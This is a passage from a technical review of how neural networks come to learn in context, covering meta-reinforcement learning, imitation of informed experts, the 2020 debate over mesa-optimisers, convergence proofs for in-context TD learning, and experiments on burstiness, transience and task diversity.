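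Rentschler and Roberts have another explanation, which they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. When the model has little evidence, its choices vary almost at random with the details of its history, and they settle as evidence accumulates. Rentschler and Roberts had also trained the model on records of random play, so it saw the results of exploration without having to choose to explore. Later episodes mattered more in a grid world where the agent has to find a goal and avoid holes, with a score of 0.67 when those episodes counted and 0.41 when they did not.

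*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) identifies the opposite problem, in which agents do not explore even though their objective rewards it. When exploring means giving up early reward, the leading methods for training on total reward get stuck on not exploring. The two-lever problem suggests how this can happen. Early in training, the agent has not learned to use what its first pull revealed. If its second pull is random, that pull earns 0.55 on average whichever lever it tried first, so starting with the unknown lever earns 1.05 in total and starting with the known one earns 1.15. Training then steers the agent away from the unknown lever, which leaves it fewer chances to learn to use what that lever reveals.

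### A model that treats its own actions as evidence

Imitation causes a further problem when the expert knows something that the imitator does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a sequence model learns from records of this. The model predicts well when it only watches the expert. It gives each box even odds at first, and once the expert opens one, it correctly predicts a prize.

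Then the model has to choose a box itself. It still assigns each box a probability of one half, so it picks one at random. But in its training data, whoever opened a box knew where the prize was. So the model treats its own choice as evidence that the prize is there and predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half.

The mistake comes from a single factor in Bayes' rule. After an action $a$ and an outcome $o$, a spectator should believe

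$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$

where $P(a\mid\theta)$ reflects what the expert's choice reveals about the task. An agent that chose the action without knowing the task should leave that factor out:

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention, something the agent did rather than observed. The agent can still learn from what its action caused.

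The error can compound over a series of actions. Suppose one lever pays 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and the expert in the records pulls the better one nine times in ten. Starting from even odds, the model pulls the left lever by chance and treats its own pull as 9 to 1 evidence that the left lever is better. If the pull pays nothing, the odds that the left lever is better should be 2 to 3, but the model puts them at 6 to 1. Each further failed pull on the left multiplies the model's odds by six again, so its confidence in the left lever grows even though that lever has never paid.

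Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that makes the same kind of mistake in words. It says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers again the next time it is asked. Text meets the conditions for this error because people often write about things they know but have not yet mentioned.

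The problem goes away if the observations reveal the task, because the actions then add no information about it, or if the recorded agent had no inside knowledge. Algorithm Distillation largely meets the second condition when the context holds enough of the learner's past experience, because the learner it copies based its choices on that experience. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* describes a remedy for imitating an informed expert, in which the network chooses the actions during training and the expert only supplies the targets. The network then learns that its own past choices contain no inside information.

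### The 2020 dispute over spontaneous learning

In 2020, Adam Scholl published notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. Botvinick said his group had trained recurrent networks on related tasks and were surprised to find that a second learning algorithm had appeared in the networks' activations. In his account, this happens whenever a system has memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights, and the training consists of a series of similar tasks. Scholl took this as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce mesa-optimisers.

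The main objection, described in the background section, came from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who argued that any good policy for such tasks has to depend on history. He considered this basic theory and thought an agent that uses earlier payouts was no more remarkable than a Pong player that looks at where the ball is. He objected only to treating the result as important new evidence, not to calling it a learning algorithm.

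Shah is right about the best policy, and the two-lever problem also shows that Botvinick's conditions are incomplete. An agent can meet all three and still have no reason to try the unknown lever if its objective gives the second pull less than half the weight of the first. It also has nothing to learn if it can see in advance what reward each lever gives. The tasks must therefore contain useful information that the agent lacks at the start, and the objective must give enough weight to the benefit of finding it.

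Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term mesa-optimiser, agreed with Shah that the finding was not new. He added that it did not reveal anything about the networks' internal structure, and so was not really evidence about mesa-optimisation. For example, one coin predictor could count heads and compute $(h+1)/(n+2)$, while another could store a table of the 55 answers that ten-toss sequences require. They would make the same predictions throughout training and differ only on longer sequences.

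Hubinger also gave a reason to expect some learning inside the network. The outer loop receives information about an action's result only after the agent has acted, so the network itself has to work out anything the agent needs to know beforehand. Another participant objected that the outer loop could update the weights after every step, which is possible during training but not once the weights are frozen.

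Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, distinguished search from control. A search system generates options, evaluates them and picks the best. A controller, such as a thermostat, responds to its situation without comparing options. Improvement within a trial is compatible with both, so the claim that a network searches for ways to reach a goal needs separate evidence from the claim that it learns.

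Demski also asked when a good predictive model becomes a learning algorithm. A model with a fixed rule that rain always lasts two days will predict a second wet day after the first, which we wouldn't normally call learning. If the weather's patterns keep changing, a good model has to work out the current pattern from recent days, and it starts to look like a general learner. The posterior predictive formula suggests that this is a difference of degree, because the same formula amounts to recognising which coin is in use when there are two possible coins and estimating the coin's unknown bias when there is a continuous range.

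### Proofs that in-context reinforcement learning can emerge

Shah's argument leaves open which procedure a network will learn and whether training will find it. Several recent proofs address these questions for simple transformers. In September 2025, Wang, Chandra and Zhang studied policy evaluation, in which the network makes no choices. A fixed policy moves between states and collects rewards, and the network has to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. The standard method is temporal difference (TD) learning, which repeatedly adjusts the estimate $V(s)$:

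$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\bigl[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\bigr].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $\gamma$ the discount and $\alpha$ the step size. Earlier work had found transformer weights that make each layer carry out one round of TD updates. Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that with these weights, the estimate approaches the true value as the number of layers goes to infinity. They also proved that the average training update shrinks to zero in the same limit. Their loss measures the size of that average update, so the weights are a global minimiser of the loss in this limit.

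The proof shows that training could settle at these weights, but not that it will reach them. Any other weights where the average update is zero would also minimise the loss. The experiments offer some evidence that training does approach the predicted weights. Over 20 runs, the weights of 30-layer networks ended up, on average, close to them. The same happened when the training targets were Monte Carlo returns, the rewards actually collected from a state onwards. The network learned TD even when it was trained without TD, so it was not simply copying its training algorithm.

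The assumptions are strict. The transformer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that real transformers use to turn attention scores into proportions. Most of its weights are fixed at zero, and all its layers share the same weights. The prompt lists every state and the exact average of what follows it, which an agent in a new environment would not know.

Two papers from May 2026 relax some of these assumptions. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, proved similar results for softmax attention, with a version of TD that also uses errors at similar states. Their convergence proof requires the record to include every state and more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of each state's attention weight to fall on itself, a threshold of 95 per cent when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

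Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, kept linear attention but let a single layer run repeatedly. At each step the layer outputs an intermediate estimate and takes it as input to the next, which amounts to one round of TD. The proof uses an ordinary record of experience instead of a complete list of states. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that more reasoning steps cannot lower. A longer record lowers the floor, roughly in proportion to its length.

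Other proofs cover control, where the agent has to choose actions. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) built a transformer layer that reads a record of play and outputs updated value estimates, which guide further play. The layer can implement SARSA or actor-critic, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Liang and Lai also proved that training converges to weights that implement these algorithms, which they describe as the first convergence guarantee in this field. The guarantee holds only if the weights start near a solution and the training tasks are varied enough to distinguish correct weights from wrong ones.

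*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) extended this approach to Q-learning. Q-learning can improve on the policy that produced its data because it uses the value of the best next action rather than the value of the one taken. The paper's transformer weights the possible actions with a softmax, whose temperature sets how much weight the best one gets. At temperature zero, this would be exact Q-learning. But in the worst case, the number of training steps needed near a solution grows with the fifth power of the inverse temperature, so halving the temperature multiplies it by 32. The trained networks still picked the same best action as Q-learning nearly every time.

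In both control papers, the transformer learns to reproduce a textbook algorithm's updates, so its adaptation is distilled rather than emergent. Xie and colleagues make the same distinction in *Beyond Linear Attention*, where they count an update rule as emergent only if the training targets do not already contain it. Exploration in the control papers comes from randomness built into how the agent picks actions. The proofs without a teacher cover only tasks with no actions to choose. None of the five shows that a transformer trained on reward alone will learn to explore.

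### What optimality leaves out

The derivation for prediction assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Real training is finite and can end far from that minimum. RL² did worse than the Gittins index on long bandit problems, even though its architecture could represent a better strategy. Training also falls short of the optimum when agents get stuck not exploring.

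The network also needs enough capacity to track what matters in its history. For coins this is easy, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, but the network only has to distinguish 11 possible counts of heads. If the order did matter, the number of cases could double with every toss. A network too small to distinguish them all would have to treat some different histories alike, and the optimality result doesn't determine which ones.

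Even the ideal network can fail on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose it was trained only on coins that land heads 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, and is then given a fair coin. After 52 heads and 48 tails, it predicts heads on the next toss with a probability of almost 90 per cent. If tails then pull ahead by a few tosses, that probability drops to about 10 per cent. The prediction will keep swinging between the two however many tosses follow, because the network's prior gives no weight to a fair coin. A real network might do better or worse, since its training would almost never have included a sequence so evenly split.

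## Experiments in which in-context learning appears unrequested

Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 did better when its prompt contained worked examples, although nobody had designed its training to produce this. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3 per cent correctly with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with several. It could also use an invented word in a sentence when given a single definition. Across eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the gain from examples often grew with model size.

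The examples in the prompt cannot contain the answer to a new trivia question, so they probably helped by showing GPT-3 what sort of answer to give. Researchers cannot tell from GPT-3 alone which feature of its training produced in-context learning, because ordinary text has too many features at once, so they have trained small networks on artificial data whose features they can change one at a time.

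### Data that suit both memory and context

The background section described a network that reads eight labelled images of handwritten characters and predicts the label of a ninth. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) introduced this design in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They suspected that the statistics of text could produce in-context learning (ICL) without an objective that requires it. Because the labels were fixed, a network could instead memorise about 1,600 of them through in-weights learning (IWL).

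The researchers mixed two kinds of training sequence. In a "bursty" sequence, the ninth image's character also appears three times among the first eight, so the network can find a match and copy its label. A second character also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by always choosing the most common label. In the other kind, the characters are random and a match is unlikely, so the network has to rely on memory. Text is bursty in the same sense, since a surname that is rare overall may occur a dozen times in one news story.

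To measure ICL, Chan and colleagues showed each trained network two characters it had never seen, with four drawings of each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random. The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the networks did on this test and the worse they remembered the training labels. The number of characters in training had a similar effect. With 90 per cent of sequences bursty, ICL improved when the researchers increased the number from 100 to 1,600, and again when they made 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images.

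Even after the same number of exposures per character, the network with 1,600 characters had memorised much less than those with fewer, so fewer chances to memorise each character do not fully explain the effect of a larger set.

Chan and colleagues also strengthened ICL by giving each character several possible labels, but only one within any sequence. Using 20 people's drawings of each character instead of one repeated image strengthened it too. The second result surprised them because varied drawings make it harder to find a match in the context, but variation evidently hampers memorising even more than it hampers matching.

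None of these networks was good at both ICL and IWL, although language models plainly are. Chan and colleagues produced both in one network by making some characters much commoner than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the character of rank $x$ appears with probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{s}},$$

and the exponent $s$ sets how uneven the frequencies are. With $s=0$, all characters are equally common, and the network learned only from context. With a large $s$, it memorised the commonest characters and lost ICL. With $s=1$, it did both. The ten commonest of the 12,800 characters then make up about 29 per cent of all appearances, which is enough for the network to memorise them, while it never memorised the rare ones. Word frequencies in many languages follow an exponent close to 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ in other training set-ups.

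Recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on the ICL test, even after a thorough search for good training settings. RL² and the agent of Wang and colleagues were also recurrent, and they adapted well when their objective rewarded it, so the failure can't come from a general inability to adapt. Recurrent networks can also learn in context without such an objective. Xie et al. (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on artificial text and found ICL in both (*An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*).

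*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduces the effects of burstiness, large numbers of classes and skewed frequencies on in-context learning in a minimal transformer that contains only attention.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In 2023, Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment in a setting where ICL had looked especially strong, with 12 layers, 1,600 characters and only bursty sequences, and trained for up to 50 million steps. ICL peaked after the earlier study's stopping point, then slowly disappeared. Singh and colleagues call this pattern transience.

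They looked for conditions that would prevent it. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Using more characters raised the peak and slowed the decline, and a Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline. With an exponent of 2, ICL never appeared. They also replaced the images with numerical representations of words and word pieces from LLaMA, a family of language models. ICL then peaked lower and faded sooner, although this data set was also smaller.

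The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With a moderate penalty, ICL lasted for as long as the researchers trained the network, though the fading returned if the penalty was too strong. They conclude that copying from the context requires smaller weights overall than memorising does. But the regularised networks memorised little or nothing, and the only way the researchers found to get both abilities was to stop training at the right time.

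Other experiments suggested that memorising displaces ICL. Wider networks, which have more room for both, kept ICL longer. Penalising the weights of the feed-forward layers, where earlier studies had located stored facts, reduced the fading, whereas penalising only those of the attention layers did not prevent it.

### Why it appears before it fades

Competition can explain why ICL fades, but not why it appears. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this question in a two-layer network. The network read two labelled images and then had to label a third, which always showed the same character as one of the first two.

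The researchers first found that the network had not ended up with ordinary memorisation. In training, for example, one character might always have the label 24 and another always 25. They swapped the two labels in the context and asked for the first character's label. Early in training the network copied 25 from the context, but late in training it answered 24, the label it had memorised.

Yet the late network also depended on the context. When the right label was missing from the context, the network produced it only 0.08 per cent of the time, against 0.008 per cent by chance. When the right label was present but attached to an unrelated image, the network ranked it above the other label in the context 98.7 per cent of the time. The network was using its memory to choose between the labels in the context, which the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

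They then trained a new network on sequences with freshly shuffled labels, so that only ICL could lower the loss. Training stalled for a long time, even though the network had no other useful strategy to learn. When the researchers gave the network the second layer of one that had already learned CIWL, it acquired ICL quickly. The two strategies share machinery in that layer, which the next section describes. As a network slowly develops CIWL, it also builds a part that ICL needs, and ICL appears before CIWL has fully developed.

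ICL never appeared when a network had fully learned CIWL before it saw any bursty sequences. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory. Their result also complicates the contrast between trained-for and emergent adaptation, since ICL came more easily in this network when the objective did not require it.

They describe the race between the strategies with a small mathematical model. In simplified form, its loss is

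$$\mathcal{L} = (L_{\text{ICL}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{CIWL}} + c\,R,$$

where $L_{\text{ICL}}$ and $L_{\text{CIWL}}$ measure how far each strategy is from complete, $R$ is a penalty for having both, and $c$ is the strength of that penalty. If $\mu$ is zero, completing either strategy brings the product to zero, so the network keeps the one it learns faster. If $\mu$ is positive, a network with perfect ICL still has a loss of $\mu L_{\text{CIWL}}$. Training then goes on building CIWL, and the penalty $R$ eventually drives ICL out.

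In the character task, a likely source of $\mu$ is variation between drawings. A network that copies from the context has to match two different drawings of one character, which it cannot do perfectly. The model therefore predicts that ICL will last if the matching image in the context is identical to the one the network has to label. When Singh and colleagues made this change, ICL persisted in the two-layer network. They saw no sign of fading in the 12-layer set-up either, though that comparison is weaker because ICL had not completely faded in the unmodified run.

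### Recognising a known task or learning a new one

The character experiments test whether a network relies on copying or memory. Other experiments test whether a network can learn a task that was absent from its training, or can only identify which of its training tasks it faces. In theory, it should be limited to the training tasks. As the previous section showed, an ideal predictor trained on two coins assigns zero probability to a third coin being fair. Real networks sometimes do better than the ideal predictor on tasks that were absent from training.

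*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is defined by eight hidden numbers, $w$. An example pairs eight input numbers, $x$, with an answer, $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. The network sees sequences of 16 examples from the same task and has to predict each answer from its $x$ and the examples before it. The researchers drew $M$ tasks from a Gaussian distribution, trained the network on only those tasks, and tested it on new ones.

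They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor keeps a list of the $M$ training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is the posterior predictive for $M$ equally likely tasks, so no predictor has a lower expected loss in training. The generalising predictor allows for every possible $w$. It uses ridge regression, an ordinary best fit pulled slightly towards zero:

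$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far, $y$ lists their answers and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The name "memorising" can mislead, because both predictors learn from the context. The memorising predictor uses the examples to recognise a stored task, while the other uses them to estimate a task from scratch. Brown and colleagues had left open which of these GPT-3 was doing.

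With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it increasingly outperformed that predictor on new tasks, but no longer achieved the lowest possible loss on the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences without adding tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved the network away from the generalising predictor. With 32,768 or more, it moved the network towards that predictor, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. They call the boundary between these outcomes the task-diversity threshold.

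The researchers tested whether the network generalised only because it could not store so many tasks accurately. They blurred each task in the memorising predictor's list by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still outperformed the blurred predictor. They also trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of $w$, from about 16,000 tasks at length 8 to about 65,000 at length 32. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Adding layers to the smaller transformer raised the threshold.

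Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much the training tasks differed from one another rather than how many there were. They represented each task as a list of ten numbers, scaled to be a point on a sphere, and took training tasks only from a cap around one pole. The angle $\phi$ from the pole to the edge of the cap measures the variety of the tasks. They then tested the network on tasks from all over the sphere, including close to the opposite pole.

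When $\phi$ was below about 120°, the transformer did well only on tasks inside the cap. Above that angle, it did about equally well on all tasks. With noisy answers, the change came at about 135°. Changing the transformer's depth or the number of dimensions did not shift the threshold. An ideal predictor for the training tasks would always settle on a task inside the cap, so the transformer could succeed near the opposite pole only by departing from that ideal.

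A cap of 120° leaves out only about 25 per cent of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and 6 per cent in ten. But a task close to the opposite pole is some 55° from the nearest one the network could have trained on, so the network is generalizing across more than small gaps.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few tasks for the size of their cap failed on all new tasks. With enough tasks from a narrow cap, they solved new tasks inside it but not outside. They needed both many tasks and a wide cap to generalise to the whole sphere. Even then, they may fail on tasks that are new in other ways. The paper cites a study in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks.

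### Predicting which strategy wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, looked for one rule covering both task diversity and transience. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task similar to the character experiments, and on predicting draws from urns that hold balls of several types in unknown proportions. With two types of ball, the urn task is the same as predicting flips of a coin of unknown bias. In all three settings, the networks moved between a memorising and a generalising predictor as the researchers changed the number of tasks, $D$, and the number of training steps, $N$.

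The paper treats training as a gradual weighing of the two predictors. The log odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta = c\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data needed to run each predictor and measured the size of the resulting file. The model's output is a weighted average of the two predictions, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising predictor's.

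Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity penalty dominates, so the network prefers to generalise. As $N$ grows, the advantage in loss accumulates and eventually outweighs the penalty. This produces transience. A larger set of tasks makes the memorising predictor's list longer, which raises $\Delta K$, and also brings the two predictors' losses closer together, which lowers $\Delta L$. Both changes delay the switch. It comes when $\eta = 0$, at

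$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{c\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, halving $\Delta L$ would quadruple the time to the switch, even with no change in complexity.

The rule's three adjustable numbers are $c$, $\alpha$, and an exponent inside $\Delta K$ that sets how heavily complexity counts. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these to part of the data from 11 training runs, and the rule then predicted the networks' outputs in conditions they had left out. Across the regression experiments, it accounted for an average of 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions. However, the researchers had to specify both predictors in advance, and they fitted the rule only to sequences from the training tasks.

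The rule also implies that Raventós and colleagues' threshold may not be permanent. If memorising lowers the loss at all, a network above the threshold should eventually drift towards memorising, perhaps after an extremely long time. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this slow drift at high task diversity, but in an urn task, so the threshold might still hold for regression.

Neither paper explains why a simpler solution should work on new tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026) gave an explanation for regression in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They analysed kernel regression, which combines fixed features instead of learning new ones and picks up simple patterns before complicated ones. They wrote the memorising predictor as a sum of polynomials in the prompt's numbers and worked out the order in which kernel regression learns them.

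It begins with the average of the training tasks. The next important piece has degree three and is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}}).$$

The answer $y_i$ tends to be large and positive when the input $x_i$ points in the same direction as the hidden task $w$, and large and negative when it points the opposite way. The sum of the products $y_i x_i$ therefore estimates the direction of $w$. This estimate does not use the list of training tasks, so it also works on new tasks. The higher-degree pieces depend on finer details of the training tasks, and adding them pulls the predictions towards tasks on the list.

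Turnbull and Simon conclude that the generalising solution is approximately an unfinished version of the memorising one. A network that generalises is underfitting its training data, and transience occurs when it goes on to fit the data fully. The approximation improves with longer prompts. For $L$ examples and $d$ dimensions, the degree-three piece supplies a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the generalising solution, or 64 per cent with 16 examples and 8 dimensions.

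On this account, the number of tasks matters only because larger random samples from a Gaussian distribution resemble it more closely. A Gaussian is fully described by its average and its spread, so a set of tasks that closely resembles one has little finer detail to memorise. Turnbull and Simon tested this by choosing four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. A network with fixed features learned from these four to solve new tasks, and it had still not memorised the four after a billion samples.

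They then trained transformers on 256 tasks, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers first generalised and later memorised. Choosing tasks with a smaller fourth cumulant, a statistic related to how common extreme values are, delayed memorisation. When the researchers removed the fourth cumulant entirely, the transformer kept generalising until training ended.

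This shows that transience in regression does not require competing circuits, since kernel regression has none. It does not refute the coopetition account of the character task, which is based on experiments that swapped parts between networks. Turnbull and Simon studied only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and they leave open whether the same explanation holds in other settings.

### How unrequested the learning is

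The regression studies are open to a serious criticism as evidence about spontaneous ICL. Every training sequence is already a few-shot problem, with examples of one hidden task and a loss on each new answer. With more than a handful of tasks, a network that ignores the examples will do badly, so the objective directly rewards learning from context, much as it does in RL². An earlier study of this kind, *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022), explicitly presents its work as training transformers to learn classes of functions in context.

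So these experiments cannot explain why GPT-3 began to learn from examples. Only success on tasks outside the training set appears unrequested in them. The objective does not reward this success, and above the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues, the network achieves it with a somewhat higher training loss. The same limit applies to the experiments of Goddard and colleagues, those of Turnbull and Simon, and the regression and urn experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues.

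The character experiments largely avoid this criticism because their labels are fixed, which makes memorising a real alternative to ICL. The same is true of Wurgaft and colleagues' classification task, in which each item also keeps its label. But the format of the data still makes ICL considerably easier, because the sequences are neat pairs of items and labels, and a bursty sequence always contains the answer. The network also learns only a modest skill. It finds a similar image and copies the label beside it, which is much simpler than using a new word correctly after one definition.

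Xie et al. studied a setting closer to that of a language model. They trained networks on artificial documents generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving between unseen states. The networks saw no few-shot prompts in training. The test prompts strung separate examples together, so their statistics differed from those of the training documents, but the networks still inferred what the examples had in common. The training objective did reward inferring the hidden source of a document, just as it rewarded identifying the coin in the background section's example. It therefore implied the ability, but did not imply that the ability would transfer to an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

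### From small networks to language models

None of these experiments trained a language model on ordinary text, so their exact numbers should not be expected to carry over to one that is. Even within the experiments, the thresholds change with the noise, the number of dimensions and the size of the network. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks and measure their diversity. Applying the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues requires writing down both the memorising and the generalising predictor, which is not feasible for language.

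The direction of the data effects is more likely to carry over. Text is bursty, has a very large vocabulary, and has word frequencies skewed to about the right degree. Each of these properties favoured ICL, or its coexistence with memory, in the character experiments. Together they could credibly explain GPT-3's ability. Training a language model on text with the burstiness removed would test this directly.

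The effect of model size is much less certain, because the findings conflict. In some of Raventós and colleagues' experiments, larger networks needed more tasks before they generalised, and in those of Wurgaft and colleagues, wider networks memorised more. Yet wider networks kept ICL longer in the 2023 character experiments, and GPT-3 gained more from examples than its smaller versions did. Xie et al. also found that larger models learned better from context, even when their pretraining loss was no lower. One possible reason for the conflict is that the regression networks could come close to memorising all their tasks, whereas a large collection of text contains far more than a model can store. For models trained on such text, extra capacity may be more useful for ICL than for completing the memorisation.

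Transience has the most worrying implication for language models. Singh and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers who train small models on ever more text might lose ICL without noticing, though they knew of no language model in which this had happened. Their own networks needed an enormous amount of repetition to lose it. With 1,600 characters and 50 million steps, the networks had to label each character more than 30,000 times, even assuming only one sequence per step. Most names and facts in text recur far less often, and Chan and colleagues' networks never memorised their rare characters.

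A language model is therefore unlikely to lose ICL altogether in this way. A partial loss is more plausible. If some pairing appeared often enough in training, the model may give the memorised answer even when the prompt clearly gives a different one. Developers could detect this by running the 2025 study's swapped-label test separately on common and rare items.

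## What adapting networks compute internally

Two networks can make the same predictions by different methods. In the theory section's example, one coin predictor counts heads and another looks up stored answers, and they agree on every sequence used in training. Researchers have to study the activations to tell such networks apart. One method is to train a small separate model, called a probe or decoder, to predict some quantity from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Changing the activations and observing the effect on the output is a stronger test.

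If training that rewards adaptation builds different machinery from ordinary sequence prediction, such methods should be able to reveal it.

### Beliefs held in memory

In theory, the best network for a range of tasks predicts and acts as if it applied Bayes' rule. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained networks also resemble a Bayes-optimal agent internally. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit problems with two levers each, all simple enough to compute the optimal solution. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the optimal solution.

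A Bayes-optimal predictor of coin flips only has to store how many heads and tails have come up. Mikulik and colleagues trained one translator to turn the recurrent network's memory states into the optimal agent's states, and another to do the reverse. When the optimal agent started from a translated state, its output nearly matched the network's. The reverse translation was often inaccurate.

They think this is because the network stores more information than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they leave the optimal predictor in the same state, but they may leave the network in different states, in which case the counts wouldn't determine the network's state. Training penalises bad predictions but doesn't penalise storing extra information, so it puts no particular pressure on the network to discard the order.

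The researchers also ran the comparison on untrained networks. In the bandit problems, they could often translate these networks' memory states into the optimal agent's states about as well as they could for trained networks. A large network with random weights tends to give each history its own memory state, so a translator can recover the counts from that state. Reading a belief from a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network computed it. The match in outputs is better evidence because training produced it.

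In *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) proposed that an RL² agent's memory holds a belief state, meaning a probability for each possible task. They compared RL² with an agent whose memory they erased after every episode. From the second episode on, they gave this agent the task's identity. If RL² carries only a belief about the task from one episode to the next, the two agents should perform similarly.

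In one test, one of two levers always gave a reward of 1 and the other never gave any. Both agents averaged 9.5 over ten pulls, the expected total from guessing on the first pull and choosing correctly after that. In the other test, the goal was at one end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

This evidence is indirect, since Alver and Precup did not examine the activations. Each test also had only two possible tasks, so the memory needed to carry just one bit between episodes, which many mechanisms could do. The idea still helps explain failures. Alver and Precup had found in earlier work that RL² struggles when rewards are rare. Rare rewards give the agent little evidence for updating its belief. Other researchers had found that an RL² agent trained to walk a simulated ant forwards could not walk it backwards. Walking backwards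 was not among the tasks it had learned to recognise.

### Mazes without a value map

In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent has two main ways to turn a belief about the task into an action. A model-free agent learns a value for each state or action, while a model-based agent plans a route using what it knows about how states connect. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked for both methods in small transformers that navigate unfamiliar mazes.

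These transformers learned through supervised training to predict the best next action from a record of exploratory moves and their current position. Each new maze used unfamiliar codes for its locations, so the transformers had to infer from the record how the locations were connected. In a five-by-five grid, they performed almost optimally after seeing the reward only once. They also took shortcuts through squares missing from the record.

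Fang and Rajan tested for model-free learning by training decoders to read the value of the current position from the network's activations. In branching mazes, the decoders worked only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the agent through the rest of the maze. In the grid, they worked well, but they worked even better when Fang and Rajan defined value by straight-line distance to the goal. They conclude that the network represents the geometry of the grid rather than learned values.

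Researchers tested for planning by hiding selected parts of the record from the network as it chose an action. Planning a route at that moment requires the steps between the current position and the goal, but the network chose correctly with those steps hidden.

In the grid, the network appears to place the squares on an internal map, compute the direction of the goal and move that way. In the branching maze, moving back towards the root is the best action at all but six of the 127 positions. Those six are on the path from the root to the reward, and the agent must turn left or right at each of them. As the network processes its record, it marks the moves on this path, starting near the reward. When it has to act, it takes a marked move if there is one at its current position and otherwise heads back towards the root.

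Fang and Rajan conclude that this strategy is neither model-free nor model-based. Their tests rule out planning at the moment of choice, but the network may have planned earlier, since marking a path outward from the goal uses knowledge of how positions connect, much as planning does. They also trained the network on correct actions instead of rewards, so an agent trained like RL² might solve the same mazes differently.

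### Induction heads

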